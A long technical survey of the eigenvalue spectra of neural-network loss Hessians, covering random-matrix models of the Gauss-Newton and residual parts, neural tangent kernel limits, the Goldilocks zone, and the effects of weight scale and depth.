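S thus splits into n blocks, one for each hidden unit, and its eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of the matrices M_k. Its spectrum is exactly symmetric about zero, like the semicircle distribution, but has a different shape.

If the errors and inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, M_k is a product of two independent Gaussian matrices, and its squared singular values are the non-zero eigenvalues of a product of two Wishart matrices. Free probability has another transform for products, the S-transform, which multiplies where the R-transform adds (Ge and colleagues give both rules). With half the examples switching each unit on, the calculation ends in

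R_S(g) = εφg/(2 − εφ²g²)

For small g this is a semicircle of variance εφ/2, where the simple model had 2ε. The variance of S is smaller by a factor of 4/φ, which is 8 for φ = ½, so the loss must be higher before S can push eigenvalues below zero. Adding R_G as before gives an equation of degree four for g, and the critical energy becomes

ε_c = (27 − 18χ − χ² + 8χ^(3/2)) / (32φ(1 − φ)³), where χ = 1 + 16φ − 8φ²

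The critical energy is 0.63 for φ = ¼, 0.081 for φ = ½ and 0.0063 for φ = ¾, between 5 and 14 times the values from the simple model. The spectral density still vanishes as a square root at its edge, so the 3/2 law holds with a different coefficient. The structure of S therefore strongly affects the critical energy but not the exponent.

### The assumptions and their tests

The calculation assumes that G and S are freely independent, and that the errors, the data and the weights each consist of independent Gaussian numbers. The errors have variance 2ε.

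Pennington and Bahri tested directly whether G and S are freely independent. They trained a ReLU autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on 150 CIFAR-10 images reduced to 4 × 4 grey pixels. With 20 hidden units and no biases, it has 640 weights, so φ is about 0.27. They compared the spectrum of G + S with that of G + QSQᵀ, where Q is a random orthogonal matrix. The rotation keeps the spectrum of each matrix unchanged but randomizes how their eigenvectors align, so any difference between the two spectra measures the failure of freeness. The differences were small. The test is well designed because it needs no model of G or S, but it covers only one small network.

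The evidence on the shape of S is weaker. Pennington and Bahri compared the product-Wishart law with S at initialisation, but they replaced the network's real errors with Gaussian noise. The comparison therefore tests the other assumptions about S, but not the one most likely to fail, which is that the real errors behave like Gaussian noise.

In the same kind of autoencoder, replacing the real errors with independent noise can change the predicted spectrum considerably. If the inputs are whitened (their covariance is the identity matrix) and the initial outputs are close to zero, the error on each output is minus the corresponding input, and the energy is ½. M_k is then −(1/N) times the sum of xxᵀ over the examples that switch unit k on, which is half of a Wishart matrix, up to sign. Its squared singular values average ¼(1 + φ), whereas independent noise of the same energy gives φ/4. At φ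 = ¼, the real errors therefore make the variance of S five times as large as the noise does, because errors correlated with the inputs add up over the examples, while noise terms partly cancel. With Gaussian inputs and the same φ, the eigenvalues of S would lie between 0.125 and 1.125 in absolute value, whereas noise would put many of them near zero.

Ameli and colleagues' larger experiment has the same limitation. They computed the full Hessian of a two-layer ReLU network with 32,768 weights on 512 whitened greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with φ = ½ and ε = 0.1. They built the targets by adding Gaussian noise to the output of a network with random weights, so the errors were again independent of everything else. From a submatrix with 4096 rows, their method recovered the spectrum of the full Hessian and tracked the index across sizes. The result supports extrapolating from a submatrix, but it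 doesn't test the assumption that the errors are random.

For G, the measured spectrum had a heavier tail than the Marchenko–Pastur law. The network's structure gives a reason to expect this. The derivative of an output with respect to the weight connecting it to a hidden unit is that unit's activation, which is the same for every output. The block of G for these weights therefore repeats the matrix (1/N) Σ hhᵀ once per output, where h is the vector of hidden activations. ReLU activations are never negative, so this matrix has one eigenvalue that grows with the number of hidden units. A Wishart matrix built from independent entries has no such eigenvalue. In *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, Pennington and Worah (2018) later analysed the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which equals G for the squared error. Granziol compared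 the measured Hessian, G and S of much larger image classifiers with their random-matrix counterparts.

### Fifty thousand searches for critical points

The main experiment measured the index and energy of critical points in networks with 16 inputs, 16 hidden tanh units, 16 outputs and 512 weights. Pennington and Bahri drew inputs and targets at random from a Gaussian distribution, so the network could only memorise them. They varied φ by changing the number of examples; for example, φ is ½ with 64 examples and ¼ with 128. To find critical points, where the gradient is zero, they ran about 50,000 searches that minimised the gradient's squared length. They fitted a curve proportional to (ε − ε_c)^(3/2) to the index at each φ.

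The fits were good for small indices, which supports the 3/2 law. They are weaker evidence for the model behind it, because each curve had its own ε_c and coefficient. The fits therefore tested only the power, and many other models predict the same one. Some searches may have ended at the gradient-flat points that Frye and colleagues described, where index can also rise with loss.

The fitted critical energies are a sharper test, since the theory predicts them with nothing left to adjust. They followed a simple formula, ε_c = ½(1 − φ)², which neither version of the model gives:

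| φ | Wishart plus Wigner | ReLU refinement | Fit to tanh networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.044 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| ½ | 0.011 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| ¾ | 0.0013 | 0.0063 | 0.031 |

Part of the mismatch could come from scale. The model sets the average eigenvalue of G to 1, which need not hold in a real network, and a different average would multiply ε_c by a constant. But a constant factor cannot explain the difference in how the curves depend on φ, since both theoretical curves vanish like (1 − φ)³ as φ approaches 1, while the fitted one vanishes like (1 − φ)².

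The fitted curve starts at ½ because the targets have variance 1, so a network that always outputs zero has energy ½, and no network can do much better when there are very many random examples per weight. The curve falls to zero when there are as many weights as numbers to memorise, because a perfect fit then becomes possible. A model that is linear in its weights, fitted to random targets by least squares, would have an average energy of ½(1 − φ). The fitted curve for the tanh networks is lower, at ½(1 − φ)², and Pennington and Bahri listed explaining this formula as an open problem.

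The comparison also exposes a gap in the model. Energy is a free parameter, so the model predicts the spectrum at each energy but not which energies training can reach. The loss at a minimum depends on how well the network can fit the targets, but the targets affect R_G and R_S only through the size of the errors. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) raises a related objection. It finds sets of repeated eigenvalues in Hessian spectra and argues that random-matrix models leave open what organises the spectrum at a particular critical point. A GOE matrix cannot reproduce these sets because its eigenvalues repel one another.

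### Points where the gradient is not zero

Pennington and Bahri presented the result as a theory of critical points, but a network's gradient is not zero at initialisation. The restriction to critical points turns out to matter little. They argued that independent errors with mean zero make the gradient vanish as the number of examples, N, grows. Each component does shrink like 1/√N, but the gradient has P components, and P grows along with N. In the model's units, the squared length of the gradient is 2φ times the loss, which is not small. The random matrices therefore already describe points with a substantial gradient.

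Requiring the gradient to be exactly zero would barely change the spectrum. The gradient is Jᵀe/N, where e lists all NK errors and J now has one row for each output on each example. The gradient is zero when every column of J is orthogonal to e. For a J with independent Gaussian entries, this condition removes one of the NK dimensions, so G becomes a Wishart matrix built from NK − 1 vectors instead of NK, and the bulk of its spectrum stays the same. *Arrangement of nearby minima and saddles in the mixed spherical energy landscapes* (2023) makes the same point about spin glasses, where conditioning on a stationary point amounts to a rank-one perturbation.

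For one class of loss functions this argument is a theorem. Montanari and Subag (2023), in *Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms*, studied the loss ½ Σ Fᵢ(x)², where each of n errors Fᵢ is an independent random polynomial in d variables, with Gaussian coefficients. At any fixed point x, the value, the slopes at right angles to x and the second derivatives of each Fᵢ are independent of one another, as they are in the p-spin glass. Restricted to the directions at right angles to x, the Hessian is then exactly

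√(2L·ξ″) W + ξ′ ZᵀZ

where L is the loss at x, W is a GOE matrix, Z is an n × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers (strictly, with d − 1 columns), and ξ′ and ξ″ are constants that depend only on the length of x. This is Pennington and Bahri's model, with the Wigner part proportional to the square root of the energy, and here both the Gaussian form of the two parts and their independence follow from the definition of the loss.

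An optimiser, however, chooses its points by looking at the loss, so x is no longer fixed in advance. Montanari and Subag proved that the spectrum still stays close to the prediction at all points of the unit ball simultaneously. Like the semicircle in the spin glass, this spectrum is stiff, so the probability of a noticeable deviation at one point is of order exp(−cd²). A grid fine enough to cover the ball needs only exponentially many points in d, so the probability of a noticeable deviation anywhere in the ball is still very small.

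They also ran stochastic gradient descent on a non-Gaussian loss. Each error was an average of 4,800 terms, and each term applied a fixed nonlinear function to the dot product of the weights with a fresh random vector. With 300 weights and 210 errors, the measured spectra agreed closely with the prediction throughout training. Here φ is 1.43, so 30 per cent of the eigenvalues of the Wishart part are zero. As the loss fell, the Wigner part shrank and the spectrum split in two. That 30 per cent formed a band around zero, and the other eigenvalues lay above it.

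The sum of a Wishart and a Wigner matrix does not require a critical point, and it can describe the Hessian throughout training if the errors behave like independent random functions of the weights. In a deep network they don't, because the errors share hidden units across examples and outputs and start out correlated with the data. The assumption of free independence also becomes doubtful at initialisation in very wide networks. There, G and S act on nearly orthogonal sets of directions, so the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are roughly those of G together with those of S.

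## What is the spectrum of a very wide network at random initialisation?

Pennington and Bahri had to assume a shape for G, a shape for S and a relation between them. These assumptions are unnecessary if the hidden layers grow wider while the training set stays the same size. In that limit, one can calculate the behaviour of both parts from the architecture and the data, using a small matrix called the neural tangent kernel.

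### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs x and x′ is the inner product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′) of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. It measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on the other. J again has one row for each output on each example, so the NTK values for the whole training set form the matrix JJᵀ, with NK rows and columns.

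For the squared error, G = JᵀJ/N. If v is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with a non-zero eigenvalue, then Jv is an eigenvector of JJᵀ with the same eigenvalue, so the non-zero eigenvalues of G are those of JJᵀ/N. With 26 million weights, 256 examples and one output, G has 26 million rows, but all its non-zero eigenvalues can be computed from a 256 × 256 matrix. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) uses this shortcut to approximate the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of two-layer networks on three image data sets. For other losses, the non-zero eigenvalues of G are those of AJJᵀ/N, where A contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

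The NTK also determines how the errors change during training. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error, the vector e of all the errors changes at the rate −JJᵀe/N. This equation is generally hard to solve because J changes with the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the hidden layers grow, the NTK at random initialisation converges to a fixed function of the two inputs, determined only by the depth, the activation function and the initial variances. They also proved that in this limit the NTK stays constant throughout any fixed span of training time, which makes the equation easy to solve.

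### Why the kernel stops changing

A network with one hidden layer of m ReLUs shows the reason. Take a single input x with d components, scaled so that its squared length is d:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖ·x/√d)

All the weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1. The factors 1/√m and 1/√d keep the signals at a constant size, as small initial weights do in practice. This arrangement is called the NTK parametrisation.

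The squared length of the gradient is an average over the hidden units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a constant as the width grows. The outgoing weights aₖ and the incoming weights wₖ each contribute ½ to this constant, so the NTK of x with itself is 1.

Away from the kinks of the ReLU, the only non-zero second derivatives of f are those with respect to a unit's outgoing weight and one of its own incoming weights. Each active unit adds a pair of eigenvalues, 1/√m and −1/√m, to the Hessian of f. With m = 10,000 units, all the non-zero eigenvalues are ±0.01.

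Suppose training has to change the output by 1. The gradient has length 1, so the weights have to move a distance of about 1. Over that distance the gradient changes by at most about 0.01, and the NTK by about 2 per cent. Both changes shrink as 1/√m.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, proved that for deep networks with smooth activation functions and a linear output layer, the second-derivative matrix of the output has a norm of order 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, while the gradient stays of order one. They reject the common explanation that the NTK is constant because the weights hardly move, since each weight moves by only about 1/√m but the total distance the weights move together does not shrink with width.

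By their argument, the NTK does change in some wide networks. If the output passes through a final nonlinear function ψ, the second derivatives of ψ(f) include the term ψ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, whose norm does not shrink with width. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has a similar effect. The softmax function of a classifier does not, because the theory counts it as part of the loss.

### Moments instead of a density

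Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*, used the constant kernel to describe the whole Hessian. They worked with moments, where the k-th moment of a matrix is the sum of the k-th powers of its eigenvalues, or Tr(Mᵏ). If the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another, then at initialisation and at any fixed time during training:

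- Tr(Hᵏ) approaches Tr(Gᵏ) + Tr(Sᵏ) for every k.
- Tr(Gᵏ) approaches Tr((AJJᵀ/N)ᵏ), with JJᵀ at its limit.
- Tr(S) = qᵀe/N under the squared error, where q lists the sum of the unmixed second derivatives of each output on each example.
- Tr(S²) approaches eᵀΥe/N², where Υ holds the inner products between the outputs' second-derivative matrices. Like the NTK, Υ has a fixed limit.
- Tr(Sᵏ) approaches zero for every k of 3 or more.

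In the one-input ReLU network with an error of 1, S is the second-derivative matrix of f. About half of the 10,000 units are on, so S has about 5,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 and 5,000 of −0.01. Their squares sum to about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, and their fourth powers to about 0.0001. With a million units, S has about a million eigenvalues of ±0.001. Their squares still sum to about 1, but their fourth powers sum to about a millionth.

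In general, too, every eigenvalue of S tends to zero, because its fourth power is at most Tr(S⁴), which tends to zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues does not tend to zero, so the number of non-zero eigenvalues must grow without limit. In the one-input example, G has a single eigenvalue of 1, so the Hessian has one outlier close to 1, many eigenvalues near ±0.01, and zeros.

The first moment need not vanish either, because a slight imbalance between many tiny positive and negative eigenvalues can produce a nonzero trace. For example, 5,050 eigenvalues of 0.01 and 4,950 of −0.01 give a trace of 1. For a ReLU, whose second derivative is zero away from the kink, the trace of S is exactly zero, consistent with the symmetric S of Pennington and Bahri. With smooth activation functions, the trace varies randomly between initialisations, even at infinite width. Jacot and colleagues found that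 under the squared error its average is positive for a smoothed ReLU and can be negative for the arctangent.

The first statement in the list, that the moments add up, holds because the product GS tends to zero, a property Jacot and colleagues call asymptotic orthogonality. This follows from the vanishing eigenvalues of S, since the size of GS is at most the size of G times the largest absolute eigenvalue of S. Adding S also moves each eigenvalue of G by at most this largest absolute eigenvalue. The large eigenvalues of a very wide network's Hessian are therefore those of the NTK matrix, up to the factor A/N.

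### A network with 26 million weights

Jacot and colleagues tested the theorem on networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units and one output, trained on 256 MNIST images of 14 × 14 pixels. With biases, such a network has

197 × 5,000 + 5,001 × 5,000 + 5,001 = 25,995,001 parameters.

G has rank at most 256. The rank of S is provably at most twice the product of the numbers of hidden units, examples and outputs, here 2 × 10,000 × 256 = 5.12 million. At least 20.9 million eigenvalues of the Hessian, or 80 per cent, are therefore exactly zero.

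In networks with two or more hidden layers, the number of weights grows as the square of the width, while the rank bound for S grows only in proportion to the width. At width 50,000, at most 2 per cent of the eigenvalues could differ from zero. The spectral density of an infinitely wide network is therefore just a spike at zero, and the eigenvalues of interest are a vanishing share of the total. For this reason, the theorem uses sums over the eigenvalues instead of the averages normally used in random-matrix theory.

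The theorem does not determine the shape of the tiny part of the spectrum. Rescaling S by √m would reveal this shape. In the one-input ReLU network, it is two spikes at ±1, whereas a Wigner matrix would give a semicircle.

The predicted first four moments closely matched averages over 250 random initialisations, both for a smoothed ReLU and for a normalised version of it. S affected only the first two moments, and only early in training. In networks of width 1,000, Jacot and colleagues also measured the curvature that G and S contribute along the top 20 eigenvectors of each, and found that one contributed little where the other contributed a lot. The theorem requires an activation function with four bounded derivatives, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. The tests used about 20 times as many hidden units per layer as examples, so they provide little evidence about networks with far more data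 than units.

### The same formulas during training

With a constant NTK, the equation for the errors has an exact solution under the squared error:

e(t) = exp(−tJJᵀ/N) e(0)

The part of the error along an eigenvector of JJᵀ/N with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt). G does not change at all, and S follows the errors:

Tr(S(t)²) = e(t)ᵀΥe(t)/N²

Tr(S(t)) = q(t)ᵀe(t)/N, where q(t) = q(0) − D(JJᵀ)⁻¹(e(0) − e(t))

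The matrix D holds the inner products between the gradients of q and the gradients of the outputs, and it is also constant in the limit. Jacot and colleagues give a closed formula for the trace as a corollary, but two of its signs are wrong. The version above follows from the differential equations in their main theorem.

The second moment of S is quadratic in the errors, so it decays at twice their rate, as exp(−2λt) along the eigenvector of the NTK matrix with eigenvalue λ. Errors along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues last longest, so they determine how long S takes to decay. In the one-input ReLU network, the outlier stays at 1 throughout training while the eigenvalues at ±0.01 shrink to zero.

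Under the cross-entropy, G changes as well, because A depends on the outputs. With two classes, each example's weight in A is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This weight is ¼ when p = ½ and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Jacot and colleagues mistakenly give a formula whose maximum is ⅓. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) trained networks of width 2,000 on artificial data with two outputs. The largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ/N stayed constant, while that of G under the cross-entropy fell towards zero, within the bounds that their theory gave at each step.

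### How large are the eigenvalues of G?

The theorem reduces G to the NTK matrix but does not give that matrix's eigenvalues. Karakida, Akaho and Amari had already worked them out for random data in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), before the link to the NTK was clear. They studied the Fisher information matrix, which is G here, in networks with K outputs and hidden layers whose widths are all proportional to m.

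These results arise because independent Gaussian inputs with many components have nearly equal lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another. For each output, the NTK matrix therefore has roughly one value a everywhere on its diagonal and another value b everywhere off it. A matrix with exactly these entries has one eigenvalue a + (N − 1)b, whose eigenvector gives all the examples equal weight, and N − 1 eigenvalues equal to a − b.

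Karakida and colleagues used the usual parametrisation, in which the initial weights have a variance of order 1/m and the formula for the network has no extra factors. Both a and b are then proportional to m, so write a = c₁m and b = c₂m. Dividing by N and counting the zeros gives, for G:

| Quantity | Value | Growth with width m |
|---|---|---|
| Mean eigenvalue | K c₁ m/P | falls as 1/m |
| Mean squared eigenvalue | K m² (c₂² + (c₁² − c₂²)/N)/P | constant |
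| Largest eigenvalue | m (c₂ + (c₁ − c₂)/N) | rises as m |

Nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero, but K of them, one per output, grow in proportion to the width. These outliers exist only if the network has biases or an activation function whose average over Gaussian inputs is not zero.

Karakida and colleagues compared the three formulas with measurements on 100 random networks for each of the tanh, ReLU and linear activations, using 100 Gaussian inputs. The formulas agreed very well with the measurements at large widths, and the formula for the mean also worked at small widths. The derivation assumed that the forward signals and the backward gradients use separate copies of the weights. Later proofs, including the one by Jacot and colleagues, do not need this assumption.

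The largest eigenvalue, λ, limits the learning rate to 2/λ without momentum, and this limit falls as the network widens. In networks with three hidden layers, trained on artificial data, the loss exploded when the learning rate exceeded the predicted limit. The same formula gave good estimates of usable learning rates for one pass through MNIST in mini-batches of 500. The theory behind the limit assumes that the weights at the end of training look like random initial weights, which training does not guarantee.

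A largest eigenvalue that grows with width is consistent with a constant NTK, because the two results use different parametrisations. The NTK parametrisation divides each derivative with respect to a weight by about √m, which makes G smaller by a factor of m, so its largest eigenvalue no longer depends on width. A learning rate m times larger compensates for this scaling.

### Orthogonal or freely independent?

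Pennington and Bahri assumed that G and S are freely independent, which is compatible with the two being asymptotically orthogonal in the wide limit. If the eigenvectors of S were randomly oriented relative to those of G, the squared Frobenius norm of GS would average Tr(G²)Tr(S²)/P, which tends to zero as P goes to infinity with both traces constant. Two randomly oriented matrices are nearly orthogonal if a few large eigenvalues dominate one of them and the other spreads its weight thinly over a very high-dimensional space.

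The wide limit cannot show whether G and S are in generic position, because GS vanishes as m grows in either case. The one-input ReLU network with d = 196 and m = 10,000 has 1.97 million weights, so GS would have a squared size of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ if G and S were in random position. The actual value is 1/m, or 10⁻⁴, which is 197 times as large. The two matrices are far from generic position because the gradient of f lies entirely within the directions on which S acts.

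The two descriptions differ once the data grow along with the weights. If the number of outputs times the number of examples exceeds the number of weights, G can have full rank, and then GS = 0 only if S = 0. In this case the eigenvalues of G and S overlap, and the spectrum of G + S depends on how their eigenvectors align.

The Wishart model of G is unrealistic in the wide limit. With 26 million weights and 256 examples, a capacity ratio φ of about 100,000, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts all 256 non-zero eigenvalues within about 1.3 per cent of one another. There is no reason to expect the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix to be so close together for real images, since some images resemble each other far more than others do. Even for random Gaussian inputs, Karakida and colleagues' theory predicts an outlier eigenvalue for each output.

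Pennington and Worah found a similar fault at the opposite extreme, with unlimited data. They calculated the exact spectrum of G, as n grows, for a network with n Gaussian inputs, one hidden layer of n units and n outputs. When φ is close to zero, the Wishart model puts every eigenvalue at 1, but in the exact spectrum of a linear network, half of the eigenvalues are zero and the rest spread from 0 to 8.

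The output of a two-layer linear network depends on its weight matrices only through their product W₂W₁, so n² of the 2n² weight directions leave the output unchanged and have eigenvalue zero. Each of the other eigenvalues is the sum of an eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ and an eigenvalue of W₂W₂ᵀ, both of which follow a Marchenko–Pastur law on the interval from 0 to 4.

For nonlinear activation functions with zero average over Gaussian inputs, they proved that the smallest eigenvalue is above zero. The eigenvalues run from 0.27 to 6.4 for a shifted and rescaled ReLU, and from 0.92 to 2.2 for a quadratic function chosen to make the spectrum as narrow as possible. No eigenvalue grows with n, because a zero average removes the outliers that Karakida and colleagues describe. Simulations at width 128 matched the predicted density well, although convergence near the lower edge was slow. In another experiment,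 a single gradient step could lower the loss further when the activation function had a narrower spectrum.

Between these extremes, where the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights, there is an exact result for G in one case, a two-layer network with random data. Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling*, showed that the NTK matrix of this network has the spectrum of a product of two freely independent matrices. One follows the Marchenko–Pastur law and the other depends on the activation function and the output weights, so the Marchenko–Pastur law alone generally does not describe the spectrum. Their result does not cover S.

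### When S dominates

Whether S is negligible depends on how the output scales with width. In the mean-field scaling, which divides the output by a further √m, each weight has to move by order one before the output changes noticeably. The gradients then change by a similar amount, so the NTK does not stay constant even at infinite width.

To keep the initial speed of training the same, the learning rate has to rise by a factor of m. Since the learning rate multiplies the whole Hessian, only the product of the two matters:

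m × (G/m + S/√m) = G + √m S

In the one-input ReLU network with m = 10,000 and a target of 1, the initial output is now close to zero, so the error is close to −1. In these units, S has 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues, all ±1, and each is as large in magnitude as the single non-zero eigenvalue of G. The squared eigenvalues sum to about 10,000 for S and 1 for G. Half of the non-zero curvatures at initialisation are negative, and they are large enough to affect the first steps of training.

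Jacot and colleagues derive the same scaling for deep networks. At initialisation, Tr(H²)/m approaches yᵀΥy/N², where y is the vector of targets, so the second moment comes from S alone. Tr(H)/√m approaches a Gaussian random variable with mean zero. The higher moments of S should no longer vanish, but there is no formula for them. These results depend on a conjecture that the paper's theorem still holds when all the layers widen together, and they apply only before training starts.

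This scaling lets hidden units learn features, meaning that their responses to the inputs change during training. With a constant NTK, each unit's response barely changes in a wide network. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the standard parametrisation has no infinite-width limit in which the network learns features and its outputs stay finite. With a learning rate of order 1/√m, the outputs grow like √m after one step of SGD.

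Dividing the outputs by √m prevents this. At initialisation the last layer's weights are independent of the activations they multiply, so the terms of the output largely cancel and the output tends to zero. The first training step correlates the weights with the activations, so the terms add up, and the division keeps their sum at order one.

In the constant-kernel limit, the Hessian is therefore known exactly, but the network does not learn features. In the mean-field limit, the network learns features, but the theorem does not determine the dominant part of its Hessian. Exact results that include feature learning come from a different limit, in which the dataset grows with the size of the network.

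## How do weight scale, depth and the number of classes change the spectrum at initialisation?

The theory of very wide networks treats the scale of the initial weights, the depth and the number of outputs (in classification, the number of classes) as fixed. Each of them affects the Hessian at initialisation, by changing the size of the Gauss–Newton part G relative to the residual part S or by changing the spread of G's eigenvalues.

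### A ratio that measures positive curvature

The share of positive eigenvalues is a poor guide to how the loss curves in a typical direction, because it ignores their size. Fort and Scherlis (2018), in *The Goldilocks zone*, used the ratio

R = Tr(H)/‖H‖_F = Σλᵢ / √(Σλᵢ²)

where the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For a large GOE matrix R is close to zero, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace. For a matrix with r equal positive eigenvalues and zeros elsewhere, R is √r.

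Along a random direction, the curvature has mean Tr(H)/P and a standard deviation of about √2‖H‖_F/P. The mean is therefore about R/√2 standard deviations above zero, where R = Tr(H)/‖H‖_F. Fort and Scherlis found R² ≈ 40 at the usual scale of initial weights, which puts the mean about 4.5 standard deviations above zero. So the loss curves upwards along nearly every random direction, although only a slim majority of the eigenvalues are positive.

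They computed the Hessian only on random planes of d dimensions. On such a plane the ratio is about R/√(1 + R²/d), so it barely depends on d once d is well above R². But the share of positive eigenvalues depends on d, which is the same sampling problem that Ameli and colleagues found with submatrices.

### The Goldilocks zone

Fort and Scherlis varied the distance r of the initial weights from the origin and found that R was large only within a limited range of r. They named this hollow shell the Goldilocks zone. It appeared in fully connected networks of several widths and depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the effect was weaker with tanh than with ReLUs. Convolutional networks showed a similar effect. In the fully connected networks, R peaked at the distance produced by Xavier initialisation, which sets each layer's weight variance from its numbers of input and output units.

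They could explain the inner edge of the shell. Averaged over a sphere of radius r, the trace depends only on the average loss L̄(r) on that sphere:

average of Tr(H) = L̄″(r) + ((P − 1)/r) L̄′(r)

Curvature along a sphere centred on the origin of weight space averages to zero, so the average trace of the Hessian over the sphere depends only on how the loss changes with distance r from the origin. Near the origin all the scores are close to zero, so the cross-entropy for ten classes stays near ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and the trace is small. Farther out, a ReLU network with D layers makes confident mistakes, each with a loss of about rᴰ, and the trace grows as rᴰ⁻². ‖H‖_F rises sharply at the outer edge, and Fort and Scherlis did not explain why.

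Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, traced both edges to G and S. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the outputs by αᴰ, their first derivatives by αᴰ⁻¹ and their second derivatives by αᴰ⁻². If the softmax function also divides the scores by a temperature T, the Hessian becomes

H = (α²ᴰ⁻²/T²) G(p) + (αᴰ⁻²/T) S(p)

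where G(p) and S(p) combine the derivatives at the original weights with the new predicted probabilities p. Take T = 1. When α is large, the predictions become certain, so diag(p) − ppᵀ vanishes and G with it. S survives because many of the certain predictions are wrong. When α is small, the predictions become uniform and both parts shrink, but G shrinks faster. With three layers and α = 0.1, the prefactor of G falls 10,000-fold and that of S only tenfold. The zone lies between these extremes, where the largest eigenvalue of G is at least comparable to that of S.

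Setting T = αᴰ leaves the predictions unchanged and multiplies both parts by α⁻², so R does not change. Weights of any size can therefore be in the zone at a suitable temperature, and the shell that Fort and Scherlis saw depended on their fixing T = 1.

Vysogorets and colleagues' condition closely matched the zone when they measured the two largest eigenvalues in random 50-dimensional subspaces, but it can fail for the full Hessian. In the one-input ReLU network with 10,000 units under the mean-field scaling, the single non-zero eigenvalue of G is as large as any eigenvalue of S, yet R is about 0.01 because S has 10,000 of them. Projecting onto 50 random dimensions combines these eigenvalues, and there the largest eigenvalue of S would be about 28 times that of G.

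Inside the zone, R is highest when the network is least confident. For uniform predictions over K classes, diag(p) − ppᵀ has K − 1 equal eigenvalues, so the ratio of its trace to its Frobenius norm is √(K − 1), or 3 for ten classes. The ratio falls to 1 as the predictions approach certainty. An unconfident network also starts with a loss near ln K, close to the lowest that predictions unrelated to the labels can achieve on balanced classes. This explains why Fort and Scherlis observed a link between a high R and a low initial loss.

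### Does the zone predict which networks train well?

Fort and Scherlis conjectured that the Goldilocks zone holds an unusually high density of good starting points. When they confined training to random low-dimensional planes, accuracy was good for starting points at or inside the Xavier radius and dropped sharply beyond it. When they confined training to spheres of fixed radius, accuracy was good only near the Xavier radius.

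Vysogorets and colleagues trained networks without such constraints, using full-batch gradient descent for 20,000 passes through the data over a wide range of α and learning rates. They kept T = 1, so that α determined whether a network started in the zone. The results did not line up with it:

- **Small weights.** Networks that started well below the zone grew their weights until the predictions stopped being uniform. They then trained normally, provided the learning rate was not too high.
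- **Large weights, fully connected.** A network with two hidden layers, trained on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), still reached zero training error. Its test accuracy levelled off at 75 per cent, about 10 points below that of the unscaled network.
- **Large weights, convolutional.** LeNet-5, a small image classifier, never beat chance on CIFAR-10 at any learning rate once α exceeded 1.8, although its zone ran from α = 1 to α = 18. Its scores collapsed to zero for a growing number of images.

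The tests covered two small architectures, but the LeNet-5 result is enough to show that a high R does not guarantee successful training.

Sharpness shows the risk of large initial weights more directly. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), fully connected networks with initial weights 5 or 10 times the default were sharpest at initialisation, and their training became unstable and diverged at many small learning rates.

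Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them to a standard size, reverse the effect of weight scale. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by α leaves the output unchanged, so the second derivatives with respect to those weights scale as 1/α², and halving the weights quadruples the curvature. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) links this growth in curvature to sudden spikes in the training loss.

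### Depth and products of layer Jacobians

The derivative of the outputs with respect to one weight in layer ℓ is a product of two factors. One is the activation that the weight multiplies, and the other is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the signal the weight feeds. The second factor is a column of

B_ℓ = W_D Z_{D−1} W_{D−1} ⋯ W_{ℓ+1} Z_ℓ

where W_ℓ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ and Z_ℓ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activation function, 0 or 1 for ReLUs. For one example and the squared error, the non-zero eigenvalues of G are those of the sum over layers of |x_{ℓ−1}|² B_ℓB_ℓᵀ, where x_{ℓ−1} is the vector of activations entering layer ℓ. This is the NTK matrix for a single example.

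The average size of these products depends on weight scale and depth together. For a deep linear network of width n with weight variance σ², *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) derives the expected trace of G as

D K Tr(Σ) (nσ²)ᴰ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. With nσ² = 1 the trace grows only in proportion to depth. With 50 layers, a value of 1.1 makes it 107 times larger, and a value of 0.9 makes it about 175 times smaller.

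In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) calculated the full singular value distribution of the input–output Jacobian, Z_D W_D ⋯ Z_1 W_1, for very wide random networks. They assumed that the activation slopes Z_l are freely independent of the weights W_l, which let them multiply the S-transforms of all the factors. Each layer multiplies the mean squared singular value by the same number χ, so signals neither explode nor vanish on average only if χ = 1. Even then, the individual singular values can be very uneven.

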